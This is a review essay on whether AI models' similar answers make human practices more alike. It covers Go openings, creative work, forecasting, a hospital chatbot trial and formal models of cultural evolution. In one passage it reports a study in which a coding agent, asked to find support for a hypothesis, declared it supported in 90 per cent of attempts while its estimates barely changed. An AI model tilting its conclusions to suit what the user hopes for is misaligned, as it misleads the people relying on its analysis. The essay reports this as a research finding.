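Jiang and colleagues' work suggests how this could happen. Developers often use human ratings to build a reward model, a program that scores answers, and then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of many answers and found that reward models' scores matched the ratings less well when people considered the answers about equally good. If a reward model gives a higher score to one of two equally good answers, training makes the chatbot favour that one, and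 the other becomes rare. Companies that use similar ratings and methods could push their models towards the same favourites. This last step is plausible, but Jiang and colleagues did not test it, and they leave open how much of the similarity comes from this stage.

Models also learn from one another's output. A developer may use one company's model to write training examples for another, and the web now contains a great deal of text that models wrote. Jiang and colleagues mention such text as a possible reason for the similarity between companies' models. According to Peter and colleagues, earlier studies found that training on it reduces variety further, and that people who use the models also come to write more alike. The next generation of models then learns from what those people publish. (Whether people's practices follow the same path is a different question.)

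Web access counters the loss of variation only while the pages that models read differ. Wright and colleagues warn that the benefit could disappear if AI-written text came to dominate the sources. Web access could even make models more alike if they all consulted the same few pages.

### Evidence that models differ

In *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, Gorecki and Hardt (2025) tested two opposite fears about using language models to make decisions about people. One is that all models decide alike, so a person rejected by one model would be rejected by every other. The other is that equally accurate models disagree, so a person's fate depends on which model the decision-maker happens to use. They gave 50 models six prediction tasks, with four variations of the prompt.

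The results fell between the two extremes. The models were similar, but they rarely all excluded the same person. Changing the prompt also made a single model's predictions vary somewhat. So a second opinion from another model has some value, at least for this kind of decision. How far that extends to advice is uncertain, because models could differ in their predictions about people and still recommend the same way of feeding a baby.

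Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, gave the models much more freedom. They used two coding agents (AI systems that write and run their own programs), Claude Code with Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Codex with OpenAI's GPT 5.5. Each agent made 20 separate attempts to determine whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 human research teams had already studied with the same data. An analyst has to decide how to measure immigration, which countries to include and what statistical model to fit, among other things.

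Codex's methods were about as varied as those of the human teams. Claude Code tried an average of 53 versions of the analysis per attempt, compared with 18 for Codex and 16 for a sample of 20 human teams. None of the agents' versions exactly matched a human one, but the results still agreed fairly well. In all three groups, most versions showed no effect statistically distinguishable from zero (59 per cent for the human teams, 77 per cent for Claude Code and 61 per cent for Codex).

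This is the best evidence against the idea that AI models always settle on one standard approach, but it has some weak points. The number of versions reflects thoroughness as well as variety, and 20 attempts that all tried the same 53 versions would add nothing to one another. Codex used the same basic kind of regression in 95 per cent of its attempts. Both agents also differed from the human teams in the same direction when they combined the survey questions into a single scale, which suggests that the two companies' models share a habit.

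Task length may explain much of the contrast with the metaphors. An analysis involves dozens of decisions, so small chance differences can add up to a different method. A one-line metaphor involves only one or two, and most household questions are probably closer to that.

Users who want different things can also get different answers from the same model. When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, it declared the hypothesis supported in 90 per cent of its attempts, up from 10 per cent, although its estimates hardly changed. Two people hoping for opposite results could come away with opposite conclusions, but this variation would give them no new information about the world.

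### When the same answer is the right one

Models may agree because they are right. Wu and colleagues found that narrower output sometimes improves performance, for example when models produce efficient code more often. Peter and colleagues point out that making answers more accurate and less toxic can reduce the range of likely answers, and that this is not a problem in itself. If every model advises a parent to call a doctor about a newborn's fever, a model that disagreed would not help the parent.

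This explanation works best where one answer is clearly better than the rest. It does not explain why most models compare time to a river, since comparing it to a thief would work as well. It is harder to tell whether the explanation applies to household practices. Some ways of putting a baby to sleep are safer than others, but the question looks as open as a request for a metaphor, and the parent who asks usually doesn't know which ways are safer.

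The existing measures don't suit questions of this kind well. Advice to lay a baby on its back and advice to lay it on its front would share most of their words, so their embeddings would probably be very similar, even though parents who followed them would do opposite things. A count of claims would distinguish the two, but it would give a remark about the history of cots the same weight as the advice itself. A more direct test, which none of these studies ran, would put the same practical questions to many models, sort the answers by what a person who followed them would do, and compare them with the advice of midwives, doctors and grandmothers.

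Even when questions have right answers, it is difficult to tell how much agreement between models is suspicious. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) show that the judgement depends heavily on the analyst's assumptions. Suppose two models each answer 80 per cent of questions correctly. If they succeed independently, both are right on 64 per cent of questions (0.8 × 0.8) and both are wrong on 4 per cent (0.2 × 0.2), so their results match 68 per cent of the time. Now suppose both models always get the easier half of the questions right, and each independently gets 60 per cent of the harder half right. Each model still averages 80 per cent, but their results now match on 76 per cent of questions. An analyst who ignored difficulty would take the extra eight percentage points as a sign that the models were alike.

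Jo and colleagues analysed the answers of 72 models to 14,042 exam questions. When they allowed for question difficulty, the apparent excess agreement between models shrank sharply, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so a question that all the models got wrong because they had learned the same mistake would just look hard. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed unrelated. The similarity showed up only after they added models from other companies.

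## Do people's practices become more alike when they follow AI?

Similar answers from AI models make people's practices more alike only if people act on those answers. Records of what people did before and after they could consult AI are much rarer than studies of what they write. One of the longest such records comes from Go, whose players have written down their moves for centuries.

### Four centuries of Go openings

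In go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more of the board. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Bret Beheim, Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology, 2025) covers 118,348 games from 1600 to 2024. Beheim left out games involving superhuman programs, so all the games are between people.

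Beheim treated the first two moves, one by each player, as the practice. A game can run to hundreds of moves, but the first two shape what follows. When he mapped 6,000 games by the similarity of their first 50 moves, games that began with the same two moves were close together on the map.

Beheim measured variety as Wright and colleagues did for claims, by calculating how many equally common openings would be as varied as the real ones. Players have tried 256 openings, but eight of them account for 90 per cent of games, so this effective number is 11.1 for the whole record. More than half of the games date from after 2007, and larger samples include more of the rare openings, so he repeatedly drew 100 games at random from each point in time and averaged the results.

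| Era | Games | Players | Variety of openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Modern, 1600–1867 | 2,930 | 305 | A few openings stayed common for centuries |
| Imperial, 1868–1945 | 5,886 | 436 | Enormous growth, with bold experiments in the early 1930s |
| Cold War, 1946–1972 | 6,134 | 881 | Sharp drop by the early 1950s as most experiments died out |
| International, 1973–1991 | 15,330 | 1,972 | Peak in the early 1980s, then a decline from about 1985 |
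| Internet, 1992–2015 | 56,509 | 3,334 | Low points in 1996 and 2012 |
| Superhuman AI, 2016–2024 | 31,559 | 1,852 | Moderate rise |

The variety of Go openings had been falling for most of the three decades before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, so strong AI cannot have started the decline. Variety rose a little when strong programs arrived. The mix of openings also changed unusually fast around 2018, but the pace soon returned to its pre-AlphaGo level.

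Beheim used the record of who played whom to identify communities of players who mostly met one another. After 1945, variety was highest when players formed many small communities, and it fell as they gathered into a few large ones. At the peak in the early 1980s, there were about half as many players as now. (The highest value of all came before 1945, from a period with only 197 players, so the pattern does not hold for the whole record.)

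This resembles the virtual remedy game on a larger scale, in that partly separate groups appear to preserve more lines of development. But Go players were not randomly assigned to communities. Large communities, online play and searchable game archives all spread in the same decades, and any of them could have made players more alike.

A respected human adviser could also end a practice. In 1996 the great player Go Seigen said that one reply in a familiar opening sequence was poor. The move had been gaining popularity and had a respectable winning record, but professionals soon stopped playing it, so no new professional games could show whether he was right.

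AI programs did not have this effect on openings as a whole, perhaps because they mostly agreed with existing practice. Beheim points out that programs trained without any human games still favoured the main opening families that players had settled on during the twentieth century. Players therefore had little reason to abandon these openings.

### New moves and varied moves

Later in the game, AI seems to have encouraged people to experiment. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, up to 60 per game. They identified the first move in each game that created a sequence not found in any earlier game. Players reached that point sooner after strong programs appeared.

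The players did more than repeat what the programs had taught them, since the first new move came earlier even in games where it differed from the program's own choice. New moves also got better. Before strong AI, they scored 0.61 points below familiar moves on Shin and colleagues' index of quality, and afterwards the gap was about 0.09.

According to *Computers and chess masters*, a review of AI's effect on elite players, Go players serving in the Korean Army had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, while their peers outside the army did.

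However, play can become more novel in this sense without becoming more varied. Suppose every professional adopts the same unusual fifth move. Their games will soon reach positions with few precedents, so the first new move will come early, even though the players differ from one another no more than before. Something like this may have happened in part. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that human moves have matched the choices of a program similar to AlphaGo's successor much more often since 2017, when such a program became publicly available. In one of the most popular families of openings, Beheim found fewer common continuations in the AI era than in the internet era. Players seem to have begun playing more like the programs while also exploring variations on the programs' moves.

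Go players also have a reason to experiment that most people who take advice, such as parents, do not have. A surprising move can unsettle an opponent who has studied the usual ones.

### Stories and ideas

Experimenters can test what AI causes, which historical records cannot establish, by giving AI help to some people and not others. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story. Some had no help, some could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories.

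Readers rated the stories of writers who could get five AI ideas 8.1 per cent higher for novelty than unaided stories, and the least creative writers gained most. But the stories written with AI ideas were more alike. On a scale of 0 to 100, their similarity to the others in their group was 0.87 points higher with one idea and 0.72 points higher with five. These differences are larger than they look, because the scores of unaided stories spanned only 8.1 points.

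Later experiments have mostly found effects in the same direction. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 measured effects from 19 studies and found a small but statistically significant increase in similarity. *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), a conference paper on the same analysis, puts the increase at 0.334 standard deviations. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen AI-assisted work will be more typical of its group than a randomly chosen unaided work is of its own about 59 times in 100, compared with 50 if AI made no difference.

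Dolan (2026) reports in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that the effect was strongest when people had to find ideas for a defined problem, such as improving public transport, and weaker in very open exercises, such as listing uses for a paper clip. Requests for practical advice look more like the transport problem, so the effect on them may be larger than the average. Dolan also reports signs that the similarity appears outside the laboratory and persists in new tasks after people stop using AI, but only a few studies support either finding.

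### What scientists choose to study

Choosing a research topic is closer to a practice than writing a short story is, because the choice determines what a scientist does for months or years. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) searched 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in six natural sciences, and identified 310,957 that used AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations, and became leaders of research projects 1.37 years earlier.

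AI papers covered a narrower range of topics than other papers. Hao and colleagues turned each paper's title and abstract into an embedding, took samples of papers, and measured how far the most distant paper in each sample lay from the sample's centre. The typical distance was 4.63 per cent shorter for AI papers. Their range was narrower in all six sciences and in more than 70 per cent of over 200 subfields. Papers that built on the same AI paper also cited one another 22 per cent less often than papers that built on the same non-AI paper. This matters for selection too, because scientists who ignore parallel work do not compare their results with it.

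The narrower range of AI papers probably reflects where data are available and has little to do with advice from AI. Hao and colleagues found that AI research clusters where data are plentiful, while a topic's earlier impact and funding hardly mattered. Most of the papers used older methods that sort data or recognise patterns, which researchers do not consult about what to study next. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish causation. AI papers make up only 0.75 per cent of the total, so their narrower range cannot have narrowed science as a whole by anything close to 4.63 per cent.

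Still, no one had to recommend the popular topics in this case. When a tool works better on some problems than on others, people can end up working on the same problems even though each of them is making a sensible career choice.

### A year of conversations with ChatGPT

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) looked for a loss of variety in what people type to chatbots. They suspected a loop in which people learn from a model, developers train the next model on what people say, and the new model repeats people's opinions back to them as if they came from an independent source.

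They first worked out when such a loop would mislead everyone. Suppose that n people keep measuring some quantity and consult one AI model, which knows only what they tell it. The model gives each person's belief a weight a, and each person gives the model's answer a weight b. A weight of 1 means treating the other's belief as no less trustworthy than one's own. If n·a·b is less than 1, everyone eventually reaches the truth. If it is more than 1, people count the same evidence again and again, and the group becomes certain of a false value although every measurement was honest. With 100 people, weights only slightly above 0.1 are enough. (Qiu and colleagues note that the weights may shrink as the group grows, since people give less weight to a large poll than to a talk with a few friends.)

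To look for the loop in real use, the researchers analysed 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models over about a year. A program extracted the concepts in people's messages and arranged them in a tree, with general concepts near the trunk and specific ones at the tips. The messages are more varied if two concepts picked at random usually meet only near the trunk, rather than on the same small branch. The main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

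Over the year, the variety of these concepts fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using the older GPT-3.5. When Qiu and colleagues included all concepts, variety fell for both models. When they then excluded messages that seemed to come from automated programs, the GPT-3.5 result changed back to a rise.

The evidence that new versions reduce variety is somewhat stronger. There were enough data to study three dates on which the website switched to a new version of a GPT model, and each time the trend in the main measure of variety turned downwards. For one of the three, other measures gave conflicting results. Among the most active 1 per cent of users, all six measures suggested that updates reduced variety, but only two of the results were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage and say they do not know why the drops occurred.

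Ghafouri (2025) theorizes in *The Variance Paradox* that AI at first makes people's work more uniform, but that the shared forms can later increase variation by making it easier to combine ideas from different fields, provided that people treat AI output as raw material. Ghafouri offers no new data, and a single year of conversations is too short to test the prediction.

Even a clear fall in variation among people's messages would not show whether their practices had become more alike, because messages reveal only what people ask about. Two parents who ask ChatGPT the same question may then do different things with their children.

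### Do forecasters pick up the models' errors?

Forecasts can be compared with what actually happened, so researchers can check whether people have copied a model's mistakes. Spiro (2026) argues in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* that AI would damage collective judgement only if the models' forecasts are biased, different models share the same biases, and people absorb those biases.

Spiro took 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events, and put them to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The answers were already known. Each model's error on a question was the probability it gave for yes minus the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0.

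The models were all biased in the same direction, overestimating the chance of a yes by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points. They were also less accurate than the Metaculus crowd. Their average squared errors ranged from 0.161 to 0.183, compared with 0.084 for the crowd and 0.25 for someone who always says 50 per cent.

Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Some of the events had happened before the models' training ended, so Spiro set aside 154 questions that all three had answered correctly with great confidence, and the correlation on the rest was 0.78. At 0.77, three models are worth about 1.2 independent ones by the usual formula, 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77). (Spiro puts the figure at 1.3.)

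But a high correlation is partly due to how Spiro defines errors. If one forecaster says 40 per cent to every question and another always says 60, both are too low whenever the answer is yes and too high whenever it is no. Their errors therefore have a correlation of exactly 1, even if neither knows anything about the questions. Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but the comparison is fair only if the questions and the calculation were similar. The shared tendency to say yes is better evidence of a common mistake.

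To see whether people absorbed the bias, Spiro used 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The crowd's estimates moved towards the models' estimates, as they should have if forecasters had started to rely on AI, with a correlation of 0.20. However, both people and models tend to move towards the truth as news comes in. When Spiro allowed for that, the remaining movement towards the models' estimates was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

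The estimate is too imprecise to rule the effect out. For a question on which the models were 40 points above the crowd, Spiro's best estimate is that they pulled the crowd up by about one point, but the data are compatible with anything from a fall of one point to a rise of three. The test had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as the estimate, and Spiro calculates that detecting it reliably would take about 500 questions.

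There are other reasons for caution. Metaculus forecasters are skilled and have little reason to defer to a less accurate model. The "after" forecasts came only about two months after the launch, and Spiro represented AI advice using later models that forecasters could not have consulted at the time. The crowd's forecast is also a kind of median, so a few people copying a chatbot would barely move it, and it cannot show whether individual forecasters became more alike.

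Spiro's last test compared the pattern of errors across five subjects. Before ChatGPT, people tended to overestimate the chance of a yes on the same subjects as the models did, with a correlation of 0.87. On technology, both biases were about 25 points. After ChatGPT, the correlation was −0.28, the opposite of what copying would produce. But each correlation rests on only five subjects, the later period had only 60 questions, and the change could easily have arisen by chance.

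The early resemblance suggests that the models learned these biases from people. If so, AI may add few new errors to forecasting, but it could make old ones harder to correct, because a forecaster who asks a model may get her own bias repeated when a colleague might have had a different one.

### What patients and farmers did

The best evidence on behaviour comes from *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), an experiment covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a large public hospital in China. Randomly chosen patients got access to a chatbot before they saw the doctor. The chatbot consistently favoured diagnostic tests over antibiotics and traditional Chinese medicine. It recommended tests without reservation 94.5 per cent of the time, but attached warnings to 87.6 per cent of its mentions of antibiotics and 90.8 per cent of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine.

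The chatbot gave many patients the same advice, and medical practice moved in the direction it advised, although only 17 per cent of the patients with access used it. Access reduced the share of patients who received a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87 per cent, and raised the share who had tests by 2.7 points, from 23 per cent. Chen and colleagues estimate that prescriptions fell by 27 points among patients who used the chatbot.

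Chen and colleagues did not measure whether practices became more alike, but they found that prescribing fell most among the doctors who had prescribed most, which would tend to make doctors more alike. Their figures also suggest that patients became less alike in whether they received a prescription. When 87 per cent received one, the chance that two randomly chosen patients differed was 23 per cent (2 × 0.87 × 0.13). When 82.4 per cent received one, the chance was 29 per cent.

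So uniform advice reduces variety from the start only when it favours what most people already do. When it goes against what most people do, it adds variety until half of them have switched, and then reduces it. Language models tend to give common answers, so the first case may be the usual one, but the hospital was an exception.

Chen and colleagues also withheld the chatbot from a comparison group of patients, and found no sign that doctors changed how they treated this group. If every patient had consulted the same chatbot, there would have been no comparison group, and a gradual fall in prescriptions might have had many explanations.

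Farming would be a natural place to look for similar effects, because farmers have long learned by watching their neighbours' fields. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes five AI services in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar, and reports high satisfaction in a study of 800 farmers. *Pezego-HITL* (2026) describes a service in Ghana in which agricultural officers check the AI's advice. Most of the 36 farmers surveyed believed the service had saved much of their harvest. These findings are good reasons to expect that farmers will follow the advice, but they do not show whether neighbouring farms now plant or spray in the same way.

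None of these studies followed parents, business owners or people managing their savings, so they don't show whether AI has made those people's practices more alike.

### How far texts are a guide to practices

Polishing a text with AI can hide differences between writers that still exist. *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2026) reviews research in which language models polished social media posts, news articles and personal essays. The polishing made it harder to infer the writers' politics, personality, gender or age from the text.

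Evidence about text is more useful when it covers the ideas people chose as well as the wording. The experiments on stories and ideas give good reason to think that people adopt a model's suggestions often enough to become more alike. But a writer can use a suggested story idea at little risk and without anyone's agreement, whereas a farmer who changes crops risks a season's income, and a patient who wants fewer medicines has to persuade a doctor. In the Chinese hospital, the effects appeared mainly among doctors who said they were open to patients' views.

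For this reason, the increase of a third of a standard deviation in creative work is not a reliable estimate for childcare or farming, where the effect could be smaller, larger or, for a time, reversed. Trials of AI advice could provide a proper estimate with little extra work if they reported how much people's practices differed as well as the average. A hospital trial, for example, would compare how much prescribing rates vary between doctors for patients with the chatbot and for patients without it.

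## What happens to improvement when everyone learns through the same AI?

People have used chatbots widely for only a few years, while a skill such as preparing manioc improves over generations. So nobody has watched a population learn through AI for long enough to see whether its practices stop improving. Researchers have instead used formal models to work out what would happen if people learned in a certain way. In most of these models, AI can slow the group's improvement even when it helps each person who uses it.

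### How copying errors improve a skill

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, set out to explain why the people of Tasmania had so few kinds of tools. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanian toolkit contained about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds more. Rising seas had cut Tasmania off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, and bone tools then became rarer until they disappeared about 3,500 years ago. (Archaeologists dispute some of the other apparent losses, such as fishing.)

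Henrich's explanation is that the Tasmanians had too few people to learn from. In his model, each of N people tries to copy the most skilled person in the population. Most copies are worse than the original, and the most common result falls short of it by α. The copies vary because people misunderstand, forget and experiment in different ways, and β measures this variation. A few copies turn out better than the original, and the next generation copies the best of those.

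The copies follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side. Its average lies 0.577β above its peak, so the average learner falls short of the original by α − 0.577β. Taking the best of N copies moves the whole curve up by β times the natural logarithm of N. From one generation to the next, the best skill therefore changes on average by

−α + β(ln N + 0.577).

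Henrich states this formula for the average skill, which changes at the same rate once everybody is copying the best performer.

In the formula, copying errors make the average learner worse, but the group can improve only if people make different errors. If all learners made the same mistake, nobody would surpass the original. Hard skills also need many learners. If α is 4 and β is 1, a group of more than about 31 people improves, and a smaller group slowly loses the skill even though everyone copies the best person available. Henrich estimates that Tasmania had about 1,000 potential learners for a typical skill. By the formula, a group that size would lose only skills for which α is more than about 7.5 times β.

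### What light and heavy use of AI would do

Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) add AI to Henrich's model in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*. They assume that AI makes copies better on average, which lowers α, and more alike, which lowers β. A light user asks AI for suggestions but does most of the work herself, while a heavy user lets AI produce most of the result. In their main comparison, light use cuts α by 20 per cent and β by 5 per cent; heavy use cuts both by half.

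The table applies these cuts to a population of 1,000 in which α is 4 and β is 1 without AI. These two starting values are illustrative, and the units of skill are arbitrary.

| Use of AI | α | β | Average learner's shortfall | Gain in the best skill per generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 | 3.42 | 3.48 |
| Light | 3.2 | 0.95 | 2.65 | 3.91 |
| Heavy | 2 | 0.5 | 1.71 | 1.74 |

Heavy use of the AI is the best choice for each learner but the worst for the group. Everyone copies the same top performer, so a person who switches from light to heavy use can expect a better result whatever the others do. But heavy use leaves the next generation with a less skilled top performer to copy.

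The difference comes from the few learners who surpass the person they copied. About 18 in 1,000 do so without AI, and about 34 with light use. With heavy use about 18 do, but by only half as much as without AI, because heavy use brings every copy closer to the original, including the copies that were better than it. Heavy users are ahead only in the first generation. If the best performer starts at zero, the average learner after ten generations reaches 27.9 without AI, 32.5 with light use and 14.0 with heavy use.

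The harm from heavy use depends little on the starting values, because halving both α and β halves the group's progress whenever it is making any. The benefit of light use depends on them more. With the values Zhong and colleagues used in their simulations, an α of 1 and a β of 0.5, the gain per generation barely rises, from 2.74 without AI to 2.76 with light use.

The effect of AI also depends on the size of the group. In the example with an α of 4, light use would slow improvement if more than about 5 million people all learned from the single best performer among them, because each unit of spread adds more to improvement in a larger group. Players of a popular game might learn this way, unlike people who learn to cook from their relatives. In a group of only 20, the skill declines by 0.43 per generation without AI. Heavy use halves the decline, and light use turns it into a gain of 0.19.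 AI could therefore help preserve skills that only a few people still practise.

Zhong and colleagues also simulated populations in which one person in ten used AI at first and others could start later, running each version 100 times. The population with heavy users had the higher median skill early on, but the one with light users overtook it after 18 generations. The formula alone would put this in the second generation, but it assumes that everyone uses AI from the start, so gradual adoption probably explains part of the delay.

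### Why the better habit loses

In Zhong and colleagues' model, heavy AI use displaces light use, although the population could avoid the slowdown if the reverse happened. People copy the AI habits of those more skilled than they are, and the share of people with each habit follows the replicator dynamics. Heavy users outperform light users, who outperform people without AI, so heavy use spreads. Cultural selection still favours the habit that performs best now, but the harm from lost variation appears only later.

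Light use of AI could prevail over heavy use when the population was divided into separate groups. Zhong and colleagues simulated 1,000 people in three groups, one without AI, one with a few light users and one with a few heavy users. People learned the skill only within their own group, but they could sometimes copy the AI habits of outsiders. In one simulation, people considered only their own group's habits 85 per cent of the time, and light use spread through all three groups. In a broader set of runs, light use prevailed only when that share was above 90 per cent. When people copied outsiders more often, heavy use spread into the other groups before those groups' advantage could build up.

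These results support light use less strongly than they seem to. The cuts to α and β differ from those in the main comparison. In the run with the 85 per cent boundary, light and heavy use have the same cut to α, which removes the usual reason for an individual to prefer heavy use. In the broader set of runs, even light use halves the spread. Henrich's formula then implies that a group without AI would improve faster than a group using it lightly or heavily, so the light use that the boundaries protected was only the less harmful of the two habits.

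The model assumes that heavy AI use reduces spread. Zhong and colleagues cite experiments in which AI made people's work more alike, but those experiments measured how similar typical works were. The model depends on how often somebody does exceptionally well, and a group's typical works could become more alike while its outliers remain. No study has estimated whether heavy use cuts the relevant spread by half, by a tenth or not at all.

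Zhong and colleagues also model only one AI system, whose effects never change. Real users can compare several, and *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) reports that differences between models reduce the loss of knowledge when models learn from model-written text. AI might also speed up each round of learning. A group that gained 1.74 every month would soon be far ahead of one that gained 3.91 every year.

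The model also doesn't allow for an AI that is better than the best human. Go players could learn from programs that had already surpassed the human champion, so they did not have to wait for another player to do it. Where AI can find better practices itself, improvement depends less on variation among human learners, at least as long as somebody can tell that the practices are better.

### Advice on one part of a problem

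Henrich's model treats a skill as a single number, but most practices consist of many choices that affect one another. The right amount of fertiliser depends on the seed, the soil and the sowing date. If a chatbot recommends the amount that the best farm in the district uses, the advice may be wrong for a farm that has sown different seed.

*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) simulates this problem for scientists. In its model, a research strategy is a set of 20 yes-or-no choices, so there are about a million possible strategies. In the main runs, the value of each choice depends on nine of the others, so a change that helps one researcher may harm another. This creates a landscape with many hills, like Lazer and Friedman's.

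The AI can advise on ten of the 20 choices, such as how to analyse the data, but not on the other ten, such as how to work with patients. Each of 100 researchers has a speciality, made up of the choices she can change without help, and specialities differ between researchers. In every round, a researcher has a 10 per cent chance of looking at her contacts and copying the most successful one. Otherwise she either tries a change within her speciality or asks the AI.

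In the basic version, the AI advises everyone to make the same ten choices as the currently most successful researcher. A researcher follows this advice only if it improves her own results. Fazelpour and colleagues ran each combination of settings 1,000 times and compared it with a community that had no AI.

Uniform advice reduced diversity by 25 per cent on average, measured as the number of choices on which two researchers typically differ, summed over the whole run. Nearly all communities ended in agreement with or without AI, so the reduction came from variety disappearing sooner.

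Losing variety sooner sometimes improved the final results, depending on how far the problem could be split into two separate parts. In the main runs, the value of each choice depended on that choice and nine others. When on average at least eight of these ten influences came from the same half of the problem, light to moderate use of AI led to better final results. When seven or fewer did, uniform advice made little difference at best, and frequent use made the results worse.

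The effect of AI also depended on how much the researchers could do without it. Those who could change only five choices on their own kept a small part of their early gains from AI, but researchers who could change 15 often lost their early lead and finished behind the communities without AI, because they had more to lose from giving up their own searches.

Uniform advice did harm in two ways. When it suited most people, they all settled on the first good solution, as players in the virtual remedy game did. People rejected advice that didn't suit them, but they had already used a round asking for it instead of trying something, so advice can reduce variety even when nobody follows it.

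Nobody in this simulation defers, because every researcher can see immediately and accurately whether the advice would improve her results. Fazelpour and colleagues acknowledge that real researchers often can't tell, especially where they most want help, and that harm from bad advice may take a long time to appear. The same is true of parents and farmers. For people who defer, the simulation probably understates the harm from advice that doesn't fit.

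### Random advice and personal advice

One remedy is to give different people different answers. Fazelpour and colleagues tested this by having the AI pick a researcher at random from the top tenth and recommend that person's ten choices. On problems that split cleanly in two, this preserved the benefits of AI even when people used it often. It didn't help on entangled problems, because a randomly chosen good solution is no more likely than the best one to suit the person asking.

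Another version of the AI gave personal advice. It looked at all 20 of the user's choices and recommended the one change, among the ten choices it could advise on, that would improve her results most. This advice helped on both separable and entangled problems. When people asked for it only occasionally, diversity stayed about the same as without AI or rose slightly, because the AI sent different people in different directions.

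On perfectly separable problems, however, random advice did slightly better than personal advice. Always making the single most useful change leads each person to a nearby solution that no single change can improve, which may not be a very good one. A version of the AI that could recommend two changes at once did better. Both versions also worked better when researchers focused their own efforts on the ten choices the AI could not help with.

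Fazelpour and colleagues tested another design to find out whether the advantage came from the fit of the advice or from changing only one thing at a time. The AI again recommended all ten of another person's choices, but it picked the person whose choices would work best for the user. This did much better than uniform advice, so fit matters even when the AI recommends all ten choices at once.

All of this assumes an adviser far better informed than any chatbot. The personal AI has access to the user's whole strategy and the true result of every change it considers. To advise a parent as well, a chatbot would need information about everything in the household that affects the outcome, including things the parent has never thought to mention, and about what would happen if she did something different. When Fazelpour and colleagues made the AI sometimes recommend a random change, the results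 were only slightly worse. But random errors differ from one user to the next, and they did not report the harder test of an error that the AI repeated to everyone.

The simulations also set in advance how often people would ask the AI. With every design, moderate use gave better results than very frequent use, but unlike real people, the simulated researchers could not respond to good advice by asking more often and exploring less.

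### An AI that learns from the people it has taught

The uniform adviser in that simulation draws on its users' current practices, much as a chatbot does when a company retrains it on text by people who have been using it. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) study when such retraining helps a population learn.

In their model, each person starts with one piece of evidence about an unknown quantity. In every round, she averages the beliefs of the people she listens to and gives some weight to the AI's answer. The AI's answer changes as well, according to

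new answer = ρ × old answer + (1 − ρ) × average of people's current beliefs.

Retraining is fast when ρ is close to 0 and slow when it is close to 1. The average may give some people's beliefs more weight than others', depending on whose text the AI learns from. Everyone eventually agrees, and Acemoglu and colleagues measure how far the shared belief is from the best available estimate, the plain average of all the original evidence.

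Suppose a majority group is twice as large as a minority group. The majority's evidence points to 1 and the minority's to 0, so the best estimate is 0.67. Two members of the same group are ten times as likely to be in contact as two people from different groups. Without AI, this population settles on 0.78, because the majority seldom hear from the minority and the majority's evidence gets too much weight.

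The next step is to add an AI that gives the two groups their proper weights, two thirds and one third. The table shows the final belief that the paper's formula gives for illustrative values.

| Weight that people give the AI's answer | Slow retraining (ρ = 0.9) | Fast retraining (ρ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 in both groups | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| 0.05 in the majority, 0.9 in the minority | 0.76 | 0.85 |

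When both groups rely on the AI equally and moderately, it brings the population closer to 0.67 whether it is retrained quickly or slowly. When the minority rely on it heavily and the majority hardly at all, fast retraining makes the final belief worse than it would be without AI. The minority soon replace their own view with the AI's answer, and retraining then treats that answer as the minority's own evidence. A slowly retrained AI still reflects what the minority believed before they consulted it.

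Retraining thus reduces the amount of independent information, even though just as many people express a belief as before. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that when retraining is slower than a certain threshold, a developer can choose from a range of training weights that improve learning for every pattern of contact and reliance they consider. Once retraining is faster than that, practically no weights improve learning for all those patterns. Fast retraining can still help in particular cases, as the first row shows, but a developer would need to know a great deal about the society to be sure it would.

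This model is not a good reason for companies to retrain their AIs less often. The truth never changes in the model, and nobody receives new evidence after the start, so a slowly retrained AI cannot fall out of date. A real AI that still recommended last decade's treatment would be out of date and do a different kind of harm. Qiu and colleagues studied a similar loop, but in theirs people keep making new measurements.

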